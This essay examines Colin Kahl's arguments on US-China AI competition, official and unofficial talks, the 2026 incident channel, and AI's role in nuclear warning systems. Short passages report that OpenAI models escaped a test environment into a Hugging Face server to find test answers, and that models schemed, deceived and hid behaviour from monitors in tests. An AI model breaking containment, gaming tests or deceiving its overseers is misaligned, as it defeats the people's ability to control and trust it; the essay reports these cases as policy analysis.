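# Colin Kahl on US-China AI Talks and the Lessons of Cold War Arms Control

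## Who Colin Kahl is and why he wants talks during competition

Colin Kahl is an American political scientist and former Pentagon official. He argues that the United States and China should compete hard over artificial intelligence while talking to each other about a few dangers they share. Kahl has joined some Track 2 talks, which are unofficial talks where experts and former officials can test ideas without committing their governments. He wants these to continue, but he thinks the two countries also need Track 1 talks, which are official talks between governments. In November 2025 he saw "zero appetite" for Track 1 talks in the Trump administration. By November 2026, however, the two governments were moving forward with a formal AI dialogue and an emergency channel for incidents, as Brookings noted in *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026).

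Kahl took the oath as under secretary of defense for policy, the Pentagon's top policy job, on April 28, 2021, according to Defense News, and served until July 2023. His biography at Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), *Colin H. Kahl*, lists writing the 2022 National Defense Strategy among his duties. The strategy called China the "pacing challenge", the rival against which the American military measures its progress. His office also drafted the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which he says requires human oversight and judgment. He left government about four months before Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed, at their November 2023 meeting in Woodside, California, to hold official talks on AI, so he knows about those talks through former colleagues, not firsthand.

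He returned to Stanford that autumn and has directed its Freeman Spogli Institute for International Studies since January 2026. He also advises RAND, the policy research organization. In *Beginning a New Chapter at the Freeman Spogli Institute for International Studies*, Kahl traced his current research on AI and geopolitics to the rivalry with China that he dealt with at the Pentagon.

### Competition with no agreed end

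Kahl made his case at greatest length in an interview with Christopher Chivvis of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank. Carnegie released it in November 2025, with a rush transcript, as Chivvis and Kahl (2025), *Peril and Promise in the U.S.-China AI Race*. Kahl began by discussing the word "competition". He dates Washington's turn toward it to the strategy documents of Donald Trump's first term, in 2017 and 2018, and thinks the Biden administration mostly continued that approach. Both parties now agree that the United States should compete with China, but they disagree about what the competition should lead to. When Chivvis suggested that this was a constant back-and-forth with no end, Kahl agreed and called competition "more verb than outcome".

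Kahl said some people in Washington hope to end the competition by containing China until its communist government collapses, which was the diplomat George Kennan's goal for the Soviet Union in the Cold War. He named his friend Matt Pottinger, a China hawk who served in Trump's first White House, as an example. Kahl called a policy built on that expectation "infeasible and probably reckless". He thinks it infeasible because China has about a fifth of the world's people and a government that is authoritarian but very competent, and reckless because such a maximal policy could lead by accident to a catastrophic war. He would settle for keeping the United States secure, prosperous and in charge of its own affairs, whoever governs in Beijing.

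If the Chinese state is going to last, Americans will have to live alongside whatever AI it builds. Kahl also doesn't expect either country to build more slowly. He describes the race as "baked in" at two levels. Governments believe that their security and future wealth depend on AI, and some of the richest companies in the world are racing one another regardless of what governments want. He told Chivvis that the race would be very hard to stop, even for someone who thinks it will end in disaster. He put the chance of a slowdown under Trump at zero, and thought a serious incident was the most likely thing to change that.

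Kahl does not want to speed the race up, though. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had warned that America would lose its lead because of regulation, but Kahl found the alarm about Nvidia's Chinese competitor Huawei "ridiculous" on the public evidence. Huawei's best chip was 60 to 70 percent as good as one Nvidia released in 2022. Huawei would make several hundred thousand of them in 2025, while Nvidia would ship 7 million chips, many of them far better. Export controls also kept China from the machines it needed to catch up, and Kahl concluded that the United States had time.

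Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, argue that the contest with China is not a race and is not worth running. This is a weaker objection to Kahl than it seems, because he is predicting how governments and companies will behave, and they may well run a race that isn't worth running. His phrase "baked in" is easier to criticize because it makes the race sound inevitable, when his own account makes it partly a political choice. He thinks the United States could slow down a little if it agreed on substantial regulation at home, but he doubts that this Congress and this president will do so.

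Chivvis said that most of what America stands to gain by staying ahead is important but not a matter of survival, whereas some of the risks are catastrophic, and he asked whether that was an argument for going slowly. Kahl answered that falling behind carries catastrophic risks too. He worries most about a war that starts through miscalculation or failed deterrence, probably over Taiwan, and he thinks AI-enabled drones could help convince Beijing that an invasion would fail. Each side therefore has a reason to stay ahead and a reason to fear the results of haste. Kahl sees no way to remove either reason and has given up on slowing the race, so he proposes talks to address the fear.

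This only works if Beijing is also afraid, and Kahl thinks it should be. He told Chivvis that the Chinese Communist Party is "obsessed with control" and does not want terrorists to have better tools or AI systems to escape their operators. The two countries disagree about whose values AI should serve, but both want it to stay under human control. Kahl is inferring this from the party's character, and he admitted in the same conversation that he was "not yet convinced" China took the question seriously. His argument shows that Beijing has a motive to talk, but we have to look at the official talks to see whether it acts on that motive.

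Kahl mostly proposes risk reduction, meaning steps that make accidents, misreading and escalation less likely without limiting what either side may build. Arms control, by contrast, means agreed limits on weapons or their use, made between rivals to lower the risk or cost of war. Chivvis remarked that a mutual slowdown is what arms control is about. Kahl doubted that arms control would transfer to AI, partly because nobody can count AI systems the way inspectors count bombers.

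### The five races

In July 2025, Kahl and Jim Mitre of RAND argued that there were at least five AI races in the Foreign Affairs essay *The Real AI Race* and a short summary, *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*. They criticized Washington for treating AI competition as a single sprint to artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI that could outthink the smartest humans.

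The familiar race is the race to innovate, in which the US and China compete for the lead in frontier AI, meaning the most capable general AI models at a given time. American companies were ahead, but Chinese companies were only months behind, helped by their own inventions and by theft.

In the race to use AI for national security, the United States had trouble getting Silicon Valley's products into the Pentagon. Agencies lacked early access to new models and were slow to buy them, whereas the Chinese state requires its companies to share technology with the military.

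The race to bring AI into the economy looked worse for the United States, at least in robotics. Kahl told Chivvis that China installed about 300,000 industrial robots in 2024, while the United States installed roughly 35,000.

The United States and China are also racing to build the world's "tech stack", the chips, data centers, models and standards that other countries will depend on. American companies invest where customers are rich, while China offers poorer countries subsidized systems that are good enough. Kahl and Mitre feared that these systems would bring surveillance and censorship.

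A country can benefit from pulling ahead in any of these races, but both countries lose the last one Kahl and Mitre described, the race to the bottom. Safety work takes time, and a company or army that fears its rival is tempted to skip some of it. When the rival sees this, it is even more tempted to do the same. Kahl and Mitre named three kinds of disaster that could follow.

One is that a rogue state or terrorist group might misuse a capable model to design a pathogen or attack computer networks. Experts at the leading labs, they wrote, expected their models to cross such dangerous thresholds in 2025. Neither country can fully protect itself by being careful at home, because an attacker can use whichever country's model is easier to abuse.

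Another danger is unintended military escalation, in which AI helps turn an incident or a misreading into a fight neither government wanted. Kahl himself is less sure about this danger than the list suggests, and told Chivvis that he could argue either way on whether AI makes war by miscalculation more likely. He pointed out that in Ukraine, drones and AI tools that support commanders' decisions have mostly favored the defender, which ought to discourage attacks.

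The last is loss of control, in which an AI system pursues aims its operators did not intend and cannot readily be stopped. In November 2025, Kahl thought that AI was not there yet, but that this could be a serious concern within five years. By the summer of 2026, he was asking about an actual case on his podcast, in the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*. In an OpenAI test, the company's models had broken out of a closed environment and into a server of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to the test. Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, explained it as a model determined to finish its task. The incident fell far short of a rogue superintelligence, but it was the sort of behavior Kahl had described less than a year earlier.

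The evidence from that podcast on whether competition makes AI less safe is mixed. Baker said that Chinese labs often "distill" American models, which means training their own on the answers, and that they copy the abilities without the safeguards. The resulting models do things that American labs work hard to prevent. Baker works for a competitor of those labs, but the mechanism is plausible and close to what Kahl and Mitre feared. There has still been some caution on the American side. Anthropic at first held back its Mythos model because of its hacking abilities, and Kahl noted that the Trump administration, which had shown little interest in AI safety, had begun to restrain releases itself. Governments and companies seem able to resist the pressure to lower safety standards for a while, though American restraint does not bind Chinese labs.

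For that reason, Kahl and Mitre wanted Washington to rehearse AI crises at home and seek "narrow cooperation" with China, starting with modest exchanges of information. Kahl went somewhat further on a Stanford panel in October 2025. In the edited remarks, published in the Freeman Spogli Institute's *How to Fix Five Big Challenges Facing the World*, he called for an "adult conversation" about shared risks and said the two countries should be able to develop governance standards for AI even during intense competition.

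### Asymmetric AI bipolarity

Kahl's view of the competition shifted over a year. In January 2025, he wrote about American primacy and how to keep it in Foreign Affairs' *America Is Winning the Race for Global AI Primacy—for Now*. In January 2026, his Foreign Affairs essay *The Myth of the AI Race* forecast that probably neither country would win. He called the likely result an asymmetric form of AI bipolarity, in which two AI superpowers each lead in different areas. A lead in one area does not automatically carry over to another. American companies might keep the best models and sell advanced AI services, while Chinese companies spread cheaper systems around the world and put AI into factories and machines. Kahl thought Trump's decision in December 2025 to let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip, made this split more likely, because computing power was what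 China lacked most.

Kahl argued that without a clear winner, the United States must adapt to a longer competition "while engaging China to manage the shared risks" of advanced AI. The reasoning appears to be that a government that expects to win outright can assume the dangerous period will be short and that it will set the rules alone afterwards. If neither country wins, both will have powerful AI for the foreseeable future and neither will be able to dictate the other's safety practices, so they will have to negotiate them.

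A reader who expects a decisive breakthrough will not accept this. If AI systems become good enough at improving their successors, a few months' lead might grow into one that nobody can close, and winning would then matter more than talking. Even a short lead has value. Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, told Kahl on the Freeman Spogli Institute podcast that six to nine months with superior hacking abilities "really matters". Kahl and Mitre argued that being first may not prove decisive, because frontier models become more accessible and the advantage passes to whoever uses them best.

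So far the gap has developed more as Kahl expects. In November 2025 he put the best Chinese models about six months behind, down from one or two years not long before. In the summer of 2026 Baker still guessed around six months and Chhabra guessed six to nine, though Chhabra believed the gap would be nearer 18 months without distillation. As of December 2026 the best Chinese models remain some months behind. The American lead in computing power is much larger. Kahl told Chivvis that about 75 percent of the world's high-end AI computing was in the United States or run by American companies, compared with 15 percent for China. Two months later, in the Foreign Affairs essay, he wrote that American firms had roughly 70 percent of all AI computing and Chinese firms around 10 percent. The two pairs of figures measure slightly different things, so they do not show a trend.

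## How the official talks went and how Kahl explains it

When Kahl called in November 2025 for official talks, the two governments had already tried them once. Those talks followed a meeting between Biden and Xi in Woodside, California, on November 15, 2023. According to the White House readout, the two leaders affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI systems and to improve AI safety through government talks. They did not announce an agenda or a date, and neither accepted any limit on what his country could build or use. They also made no joint pledge to keep AI out of nuclear weapons control, although the South China Morning Post had predicted one.

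The delegations first met six months later, in Geneva on May 14, 2024. Tarun Chhabra, then senior director for technology at the National Security Council, and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side, which included officials from the science ministry and the state planning agency.

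The two governments issued separate accounts of the meeting, and both called it constructive. The Americans said the delegations had discussed each country's approach to AI safety and the US side had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese said they had protested against American restrictions on China's AI industry and argued that the United Nations should be the main forum for governing AI. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, discussed a second round when he visited Beijing that August, but the delegations did not meet again before Biden left office.

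The two governments agreed more easily on general principles at the United Nations. In 2024 China co-sponsored an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, and the United States co-sponsored a Chinese one on helping poorer countries build their own AI capacity.

The one specific commitment came from the leaders themselves. Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents in Lima, Peru, on November 16, 2024, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. They affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting. Kahl later recalled the meeting as taking place at the G20, which met in Brazil two days later. The commitment covers only the decision itself, so either country could still use AI in the sensors and warning systems that leaders rely on to know whether an attack is under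 way. The two leaders also set up no way to check whether the other side was keeping the commitment.

### The unofficial talks behind the official ones

Experts from the two countries had agreed on the nuclear point before their presidents did. In April 2024, a few weeks before Geneva, Kahl and Ryan Hass, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, described these Track 2 talks in Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. Over the previous five years, Brookings and the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing had quietly brought together specialists on AI and national security in neutral countries, including during the pandemic and after a change of American president.

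Kahl and Hass reported that the two teams had come to share several understandings. One was that weapons that use AI should comply with international law, particularly the principles of distinction, which forbids deliberate attacks on civilians, and proportionality, which forbids attacks whose harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain. Another was that humans should have appropriate oversight or control over these weapons. The teams also shared the view that humans must control, and answer for, the final decision to use nuclear weapons.

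The teams also found that they needed a glossary. At their ninth meeting, in Munich in February 2024, they began with six entries: lethality, human-machine interaction, autonomy and automation, unmanned systems, weapons systems, and autonomous weapons systems. They compared the definitions their governments had already published rather than trying to write a common one for each term.

The term "autonomous weapon" shows why this work matters. The Pentagon directive that Kahl's office drafted applies the term to a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human involvement. In a 2018 paper for United Nations talks on such weapons, China described the kind it objected to much more narrowly. One of its criteria was that humans have no way to stop the weapon once it has started. Under that definition, China could support a ban on autonomous weapons and still keep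 nearly every weapon the Pentagon would call autonomous. Agreeing on the term alone would have settled very little, and forcing a common definition might have hidden the difference.

Kahl and Hass expected the expert talks (Track 2) to help the official ones (Track 1). The experts worked discreetly, partly so that the governments could gain confidence in dealing with each other directly on sensitive questions. The experts could also identify subjects that were ready for officials to take up, and their published glossary would help officials understand each other. Kahl and Hass suggested subjects for the government talks, including accidental escalation and deepfakes. They wanted the two tracks to run side by side and inform each other once the government talks began.

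The nuclear commitment is the best evidence that talks between experts can work. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams had reached an understanding on it by April 2024, and Biden and Xi affirmed much the same thing seven months later. The experts may not have caused the agreement, since American officials had also been pressing China on the point through other channels. But Chinese experts in these meetings probably can't go far beyond what their government will tolerate, so their agreement was at least a sign that Beijing could accept the idea. The experts could not get their governments to meet again after Geneva.

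### A favor to the United States

In the Chivvis and Kahl interview, Kahl explained the talks' poor results. He said that the Biden administration had tried repeatedly to start a conversation about AI risks, but that Beijing saw dialogue as "in and of itself a favor to the United States". Beijing expected something in return. Diplomats call it linkage when one side makes talks on one subject depend on concessions on another.

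In Kahl's paraphrase, Beijing would discuss AI and strategic stability if Washington lifted its export controls, and AI and nuclear security if Washington first adopted a no-first-use policy, a promise never to be the first to use nuclear weapons. China has made that promise since its first nuclear test in 1964, and the United States has always declined to. Kahl complained that Beijing knew Washington would refuse both demands, which made an honest conversation difficult.

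Kahl called this an "overwhelming impression" and said the people to ask were those who had been in the room, naming Sullivan, Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, Biden's White House adviser on AI. Their accounts would be stronger evidence than his secondhand one, but they worked for the side that wanted the talks and might be inclined to blame the other side for the talks' failure.

The Chinese government's public actions in 2024 partly support Kahl. Its delegation used a meeting about AI safety to protest against export controls. Two months later, China suspended separate talks with the United States on nuclear arms control. Its foreign ministry gave American arms sales to Taiwan as the reason, so in that case, at least, Beijing openly made talks on one subject depend on another.

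Chinese officials explain the same conduct differently. When they suspended the arms control talks, they said that the arms sales had damaged the political conditions for the talks. On AI, they object that the US government is asking for their help with the technology's dangers while trying to hold back their AI industry. They also want a broader conversation. In October 2026 the foreign minister, Wang Yi, said that the two countries should "not only guard against risks but also engage in cooperation" and discuss global rules, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). On this view, any serious discussion of AI should include export controls, and the Americans have narrowed the subject to the parts that suit them.

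This argument has some merit. Before Geneva, American officials told reporters that US technology restrictions were not up for negotiation. Washington had a security reason, since it did not want to help the Chinese military in exchange for talks. But its position also ruled out discussing changes to the American AI policy that Beijing most wanted to change. Kahl called the Biden-era trouble a "two-way problem", though every example he gave was of Chinese behavior. The no-first-use demand fits his account better, because a country can keep AI out of launch decisions whatever its policy on using nuclear weapons first.

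Kahl has a harder time explaining Lima, where Xi affirmed human control over nuclear weapons without getting a no-first-use pledge and while American export controls stayed in place. His understanding is that it took years to bring China to this point and that Xi agreed partly as a parting favor to Biden. The timing fits, because Biden had about two months left in office. But only people close to Xi could confirm the motive, and Kahl did not name his source.

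A simpler explanation is that Xi gave up almost nothing by making the commitment. Kahl describes the Chinese Communist Party as obsessed with control, and such a party was never likely to let a machine decide on nuclear war. If so, Xi publicly promised Biden something China intended to do anyway. This explanation is also consistent with linkage, because a government that expects something in return for talking has a reason to withhold even a minor concession for years in case someone offers something for it. When nobody did, Xi could still use the concession to end on good terms with a departing president.

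### The talks resume in 2026

Kahl's remark about "zero appetite" in the Trump administration described what he had seen by November 2025. He hoped the administration would change its mind, and wondered whether a "big beautiful trade deal" might open channels for dialogue on other subjects. Less than a year later, the trade negotiators restarted official AI talks.

Trump went to Beijing for a summit in May 2026, and Xi paid a state visit to Washington in late September. A few days before Xi's visit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met in New York with Vice Premier He Lifeng, who leads China's trade talks with the United States. Reuters reported in *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026) that they focused on trade and AI. Bessent proposed that the two governments alert each other to AI incidents. He left chip export controls out of the proposal, and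 Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026).

China's commerce ministry later said that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue under their trade consultation mechanism during this round of talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Technology and diplomacy officials had led the 2024 talks in Geneva. Bessent and He Lifeng led this round, which covered both AI and tariffs.

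Late on September 25, the White House released a fact sheet announcing a formal AI agreement from the Washington summit, and the Chinese government confirmed it the next day. Earlier on September 25, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) had written in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* that Trump and Xi had finished the summit without one.

ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quoted the two governments' statements, which are nearly identical. The governments agreed to establish a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another exchange in November, and a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. The one obvious difference is the name of the technology. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the White House used "super intelligence", the term Trump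 prefers to "artificial intelligence", and said both sides had agreed to it. The Chinese government kept calling it AI. The difference is harmless as long as everyone knows the Americans mean AI in general, but it would be a poor start to a discussion of actual superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human.

"Incident" is the word that most needs a definition. Berkowitz pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each government would tell the other. The announcement leaves open, for example, whether Washington should have told Beijing when OpenAI's models broke out of a test and into Hugging Face's server, or whether a Chinese laboratory's accident would count if it did no damage abroad. Each government will be reluctant to report an embarrassing failure to its main rival, and a vague rule makes it easy to stay silent.

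Separately, the two militaries agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, according to Xinhua's *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026). This would help in a confrontation at sea or in the air, whether or not AI was involved. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, found no major breakthroughs at the summit. It also quoted Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who thought the emphasis on regular work between officials might make the relationship more durable than personal diplomacy between two leaders would.

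On November 10 Bessent said he expected the dialogue to let the two sides exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to ChinaTechNews's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also wanted to prevent misunderstandings between the two systems, and described the incident channel as something the two sides had agreed to establish.

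Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, at that year's APEC summit. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not launch major military operations by itself. This goes well beyond the nuclear commitment in Lima, if both governments mean it. So far only the American side has publicly described the agreement. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for closer communication on the safety risks of AI and for AI to remain under human control, but the article does not mention military decisions. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that more than a week after the summit, neither government had explained how the agreement would work.

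It is also unclear whether the dialogue's promised November session took place. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, but he did not mention a session in his remarks afterwards, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua's account of the summit doesn't mention one either. Neither report describes the incident channel as operating.

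The reasons for the change in Washington are also unclear. The September announcement followed weeks of calls from prominent people in technology and politics for stricter regulation. Kahl had thought an incident was most likely to make governments more cautious. There had been incidents by then, but nothing Trump or Bessent said shows that a particular one persuaded them. When Trump agreed to the alert system, he said he was still reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. Bessent told CNBC that American laboratories had to stay ahead and that the military agreement had nothing to do with competition. The administration was now competing and talking at the same time, as Kahl had recommended.

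The new talks also cast some doubt on Kahl's diagnosis. If Beijing had insisted on relief from export controls before discussing AI, the September dialogue would not have happened. On November 16, three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers can rent in overseas data centers. Xi still called for more communication on AI.

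Beijing may simply have grown more worried about AI, which would fit its statements. But it was also getting other things from the relationship. In September the two governments extended their trade truce by two months and carried forward plans to cut tariffs on about $30 billion of goods in each direction. Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States does not support Taiwan's independence, according to Xinhua. If Beijing regards dialogue as a favor, it would find that favor easier to grant during such an exchange, without attaching a condition to the AI talks themselves. A milder version of Kahl's diagnosis could therefore still be right, in which Beijing talks about AI when it is benefiting from the relationship as a whole.

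His hope about trade has held up better, although the two governments had not finished a trade deal when they began to talk about AI. The trade negotiations were enough because they gave senior officials a regular reason to meet and a chance to raise AI. But a trade dispute could now interrupt the AI talks too. In CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), analysts warned that the new chip restrictions and the unfinished tariff deal would test the improvement in relations. The tariff cuts and the future of the truce were still unsettled, and Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

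## What Kahl thinks the two governments should discuss

The September 2026 agreement created a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, but the two governments announced little about which topics it would cover. Kahl had been suggesting topics since before the first official talks. His list has changed somewhat, but he has always looked for dangers that threaten both countries, because China would have its own reasons to discuss those.

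### Dangers to both countries

In the Brookings article of April 2024, Kahl and Ryan Hass listed topics for the two governments to discuss, beginning with military AI. They wanted officials to discuss how to prevent unintended escalation by keeping "appropriate levels of human oversight and judgment" over AI systems and following international law. China should want this too, because an AI system that attacks the wrong ship could pull it into a war as easily as it could the United States. But China has shunned American-backed declarations on responsible military AI, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI 2026). Direct talks would at least not require Beijing to sign an American text.

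Hass and Kahl also listed "areas of mutual vulnerability". AI could help someone develop and release a dangerous pathogen, or launch a cyberattack on hospitals, dams, water treatment plants, power grids or air traffic control. A pathogen released in one country could soon reach the other, and both depend on the same kinds of infrastructure.

Their last subject was deepfakes in politics. They asked how a government could identify who made a fake video that interfered in an election, how AI companies should label what their models produce, and whom to contact when a fake from one country spreads in the other. They wanted guidelines early because of what had happened in cybersecurity. The shared interest is weaker here. Beijing doesn't want fake videos of its leaders to circulate, but it also censors real criticism of them, so the two governments would probably disagree about which content is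 harmful. Kahl did not include deepfakes among the three main risks he named in November 2025.

In July 2025, Kahl and Mitre suggested that the two governments start by sharing information on AI incidents and best practices for safety and control. Laboratories in both countries build similar systems and are likely to run into similar failures, so an honest account of a failure in one country could help the other avoid it. Safety practices are harder to share because some methods of controlling a model also make it a better product, and neither country wants to improve its rival's products. Still, a government can explain how it tests a model for dangerous biological knowledge without revealing the answers.

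The 2026 arrangements resemble this proposal. The two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, and Bessent expected the dialogue to cover testing methods. However, Brookings describes the channel as an emergency one. It would help a government find out quickly whether a dangerous event was an accident or an attack, but it would not necessarily carry regular reports of smaller failures that laboratories could learn from.

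By November 2025, Kahl's greatest near-term worry was a catastrophic cyberattack. In the Chivvis and Kahl interview, he said AI coding tools let people with little training produce software by describing what they want, and also make skilled hackers faster. He imagined an attack that shut down hospitals, the East Coast power grid or the stock market.

He also feared that AI would help terrorists create a pathogen that is deadlier than COVID, spreads more easily and takes longer to cause symptoms. Terrorists have mostly avoided biological weapons, and they would still need a laboratory to make one. But Kahl noted that many laboratories are becoming automated and accessible over the internet, and that "all it takes is one".

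Kahl argued that China has no interest in non-state actors gaining these abilities. Six months later, the Trump administration gave much the same reason for talking. After the May 2026 summit in Beijing, Bessent said the talks would aim to keep "nonstate actors" from getting advanced models, Semafor reported. The danger had become more concrete by then. A Carnegie Endowment (2026) commentary noted that Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had found security flaws that experts had missed for decades, and predicted that Chinese models would soon be able to do the same.

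The two governments' shared interest in cybersecurity is limited. Kahl told Chivvis that China has planted malware in much of America's critical infrastructure, probably so that it could cut off electricity in a war. The governments can agree to stop criminals from shutting down power grids and still prepare to shut down each other's. If an AI model finds a flaw in software that both countries use, a government that warns its rival also gives up a way to attack that rival. Pathogens look like a better subject for cooperation, because an engineered pandemic would be very hard to confine to one country.

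### Control without shared values

Kahl also worried about loss of control. He said advanced models had already schemed and deceived people in tests, and had hidden bad behavior from the people monitoring them. But he did not consider this a present danger, because AI systems weren't connected to enough of the world and weren't effective enough as agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). Since then, agents such as the OpenAI models that reached Hugging Face's server have caused trouble outside their tests, so his point about weak agents is less convincing now.

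Kahl expects the Chinese Communist Party to share this worry because it is so concerned with control, even though the two governments disagree considerably about which values AI should serve. Master's students in a course he teaches write memos on how the president should handle a crisis in the South China Sea, then ask one American and one Chinese model how China would respond to their recommendations. Kahl says the answers are very different. He also says that Chinese models evade questions about subjects such as Tiananmen Square or repeat the party's position.

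A method that makes a model obey its developers will work for developers with very different values, so the two countries could exchange safety methods without first settling their political differences. But American help could also make Chinese models more reliable at censorship, a risk Kahl didn't discuss with Chivvis. The risk seems worth taking for methods that prevent an AI system from escaping everyone's control, since such a system could harm both countries. It is harder to justify for methods that mainly make a model more obedient in ordinary use.

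The Center for American Progress (2026), a liberal think tank, wanted the two governments to go further and use the September dialogue to share their concerns about losing control of AI and begin discussing how to moderate the speed of its development. Kahl would welcome their sharing those concerns, but he doubts that either government would slow down or force its companies to.

Kahl's argument also depends on Beijing seeing its interests as he does, and he had doubts about that. His answer was that Washington should "call them out". Jacob Stokes, who has written with Kahl on AI and nuclear weapons, made this argument more fully. Stokes (2026) argued that if China withdraws from talks on military AI or uses them to grandstand, other countries will see that Washington was the responsible side. That is a good reason for the United States to offer talks, but it doesn't make the talks more likely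 to succeed.

### AI and nuclear weapons

Kahl told Chivvis that official talks could go beyond AI to nuclear weapons, space and cyber operations, because these subjects are increasingly entangled. He had studied the connection between AI and nuclear weapons in *Averting AI Armageddon*, a February 2025 report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He wrote it with Stokes, Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Nicholas Lokker. They start by observing that China is building up its nuclear arsenal, so the United States and Russia no longer dominate the nuclear order by themselves, while all three countries are bringing AI into their militaries.

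The report covers three areas where AI and nuclear weapons overlap. One is nuclear command, control and communications, which consists of the people, sensors and networks a state uses to detect an attack and to order or withhold the use of nuclear weapons. An AI model that examines radar signals for incoming missiles would fall in this area.

Another topic is the nuclear balance. Each country wants to be sure that enough of its weapons would survive an attack for it to retaliate. If AI made it much easier to find submarines or mobile missile launchers, a country might fear losing its weapons and feel pressure to use them early.

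The remaining area is the entanglement of nuclear forces with conventional forces that use AI. China's DF-26 missile, for example, can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead, so an enemy that finds a DF-26 launcher may not know which it carries. SIPRI lists the missile's guidance among China's uses of AI in nuclear and related systems.

Kahl and his co-authors do not treat every use of AI in these areas as equally dangerous. They argue that the degree of risk depends on three factors:

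- **The role of humans.** It matters what people decide for themselves and whether they can question what the AI system tells them.
- **Single points of failure.** A system is a single point of failure if everything else depends on it and nothing can take over when it goes wrong.
- **The offense-defense balance.** If AI helps attackers more than defenders, each side has more reason to strike first.

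They make eight recommendations to American policymakers, most of which do not need Beijing's consent. The United States could build up its own expertise, consult its allies, consider AI when it reviews its nuclear arsenal, and use AI to make its satellites and computer networks harder to attack. It could also develop criteria for exactly how and when to keep humans involved in nuclear processes.

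In their other, diplomatic recommendations, Kahl and his co-authors want the United States to include AI in talks on nuclear and other strategic risks, and to promote norms for using AI safely around nuclear weapons. They also want Washington to work with Beijing and Moscow on a full range of ways to lower risks and handle crises, though they admit there are obstacles. This sounds more ambitious than the "narrow cooperation" Kahl and Mitre proposed five months later, but the two are compatible if each step is modest. Governments can take many steps to avoid misunderstandings without limiting anyone's weapons.

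### An illustration: a warning in a Taiwan crisis

A hypothetical example, which is not from the CNAS report, shows how the three factors work. Suppose Chinese warships have surrounded Taiwan and American forces are on alert. An American AI system combines satellite images, radar data and intercepted messages. It estimates a 90 percent chance that a group of DF-26 launchers will fire at the American base on Guam within 20 minutes and recommends destroying the launchers before they fire. The president must decide whether to approve a strike with conventional missiles.

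A human makes the decision, but how good it is depends on whether anyone can check the warning in time. Analysts who can examine the images may notice that the launchers are returning from an exercise, but if they have only the figure of 90 percent, the president's approval adds little protection. Experts at a workshop described by the Federation of American Scientists (2025) similarly worried less about AI output that people have time to check than about uncheckable output meant to support a rapid decision.

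Even trained operators can misunderstand an automated system. In 2003, the US Army's Patriot air defense system shot down two friendly aircraft. According to CNAS (2026), humans were "in the loop" both times, but automation had contributed to their lack of understanding of how the system worked.

The system might also be a single point of failure. If one model interprets the data from satellites, radar and intercepted messages, one error or a clever Chinese decoy could make all three appear to support the same false conclusion. The president may find their agreement reassuring because they look like independent sources. A separate team that works from the original data would make this kind of mistake less likely.

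The offense-defense balance determines how dangerous it is to wait before acting on a warning. If American forces can destroy missile launchers but cannot stop the missiles once they are fired, the president has a strong reason to act on an uncertain warning. The president can wait to see whether the warning was right if Guam is well defended or the aircraft there have already moved elsewhere. AI could make either situation more likely, because it can help find launchers and shoot down missiles.

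Now suppose the president approves the strike. Chinese leaders see American missiles destroying launchers that may carry nuclear weapons. They have to work out whether the United States is protecting Guam or trying to disarm China, and they too may have to rely on AI, since SIPRI reports that China has built it into radars and early warning platforms. The conventional battle over Taiwan could now become a nuclear war, even though neither government has let a machine decide to use a nuclear weapon.

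A better AI system could also prevent this crisis by correctly identifying the exercise, so that the president would know no attack was coming. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (2025) lists greater confidence in warnings among AI's possible benefits and new paths to nuclear escalation among its risks. Removing AI from warning systems would therefore not always make the two countries safer. In September 2026, however, Biddle's *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care* described a real scare between the two countries and blamed AI for it.

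### What human control leaves open

In Lima, Biden and Xi paired their nuclear commitment with a broader statement about developing military AI prudently and responsibly, the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported. The statement could cover warning systems and military advice, but it is too vague to show what either country should do differently.

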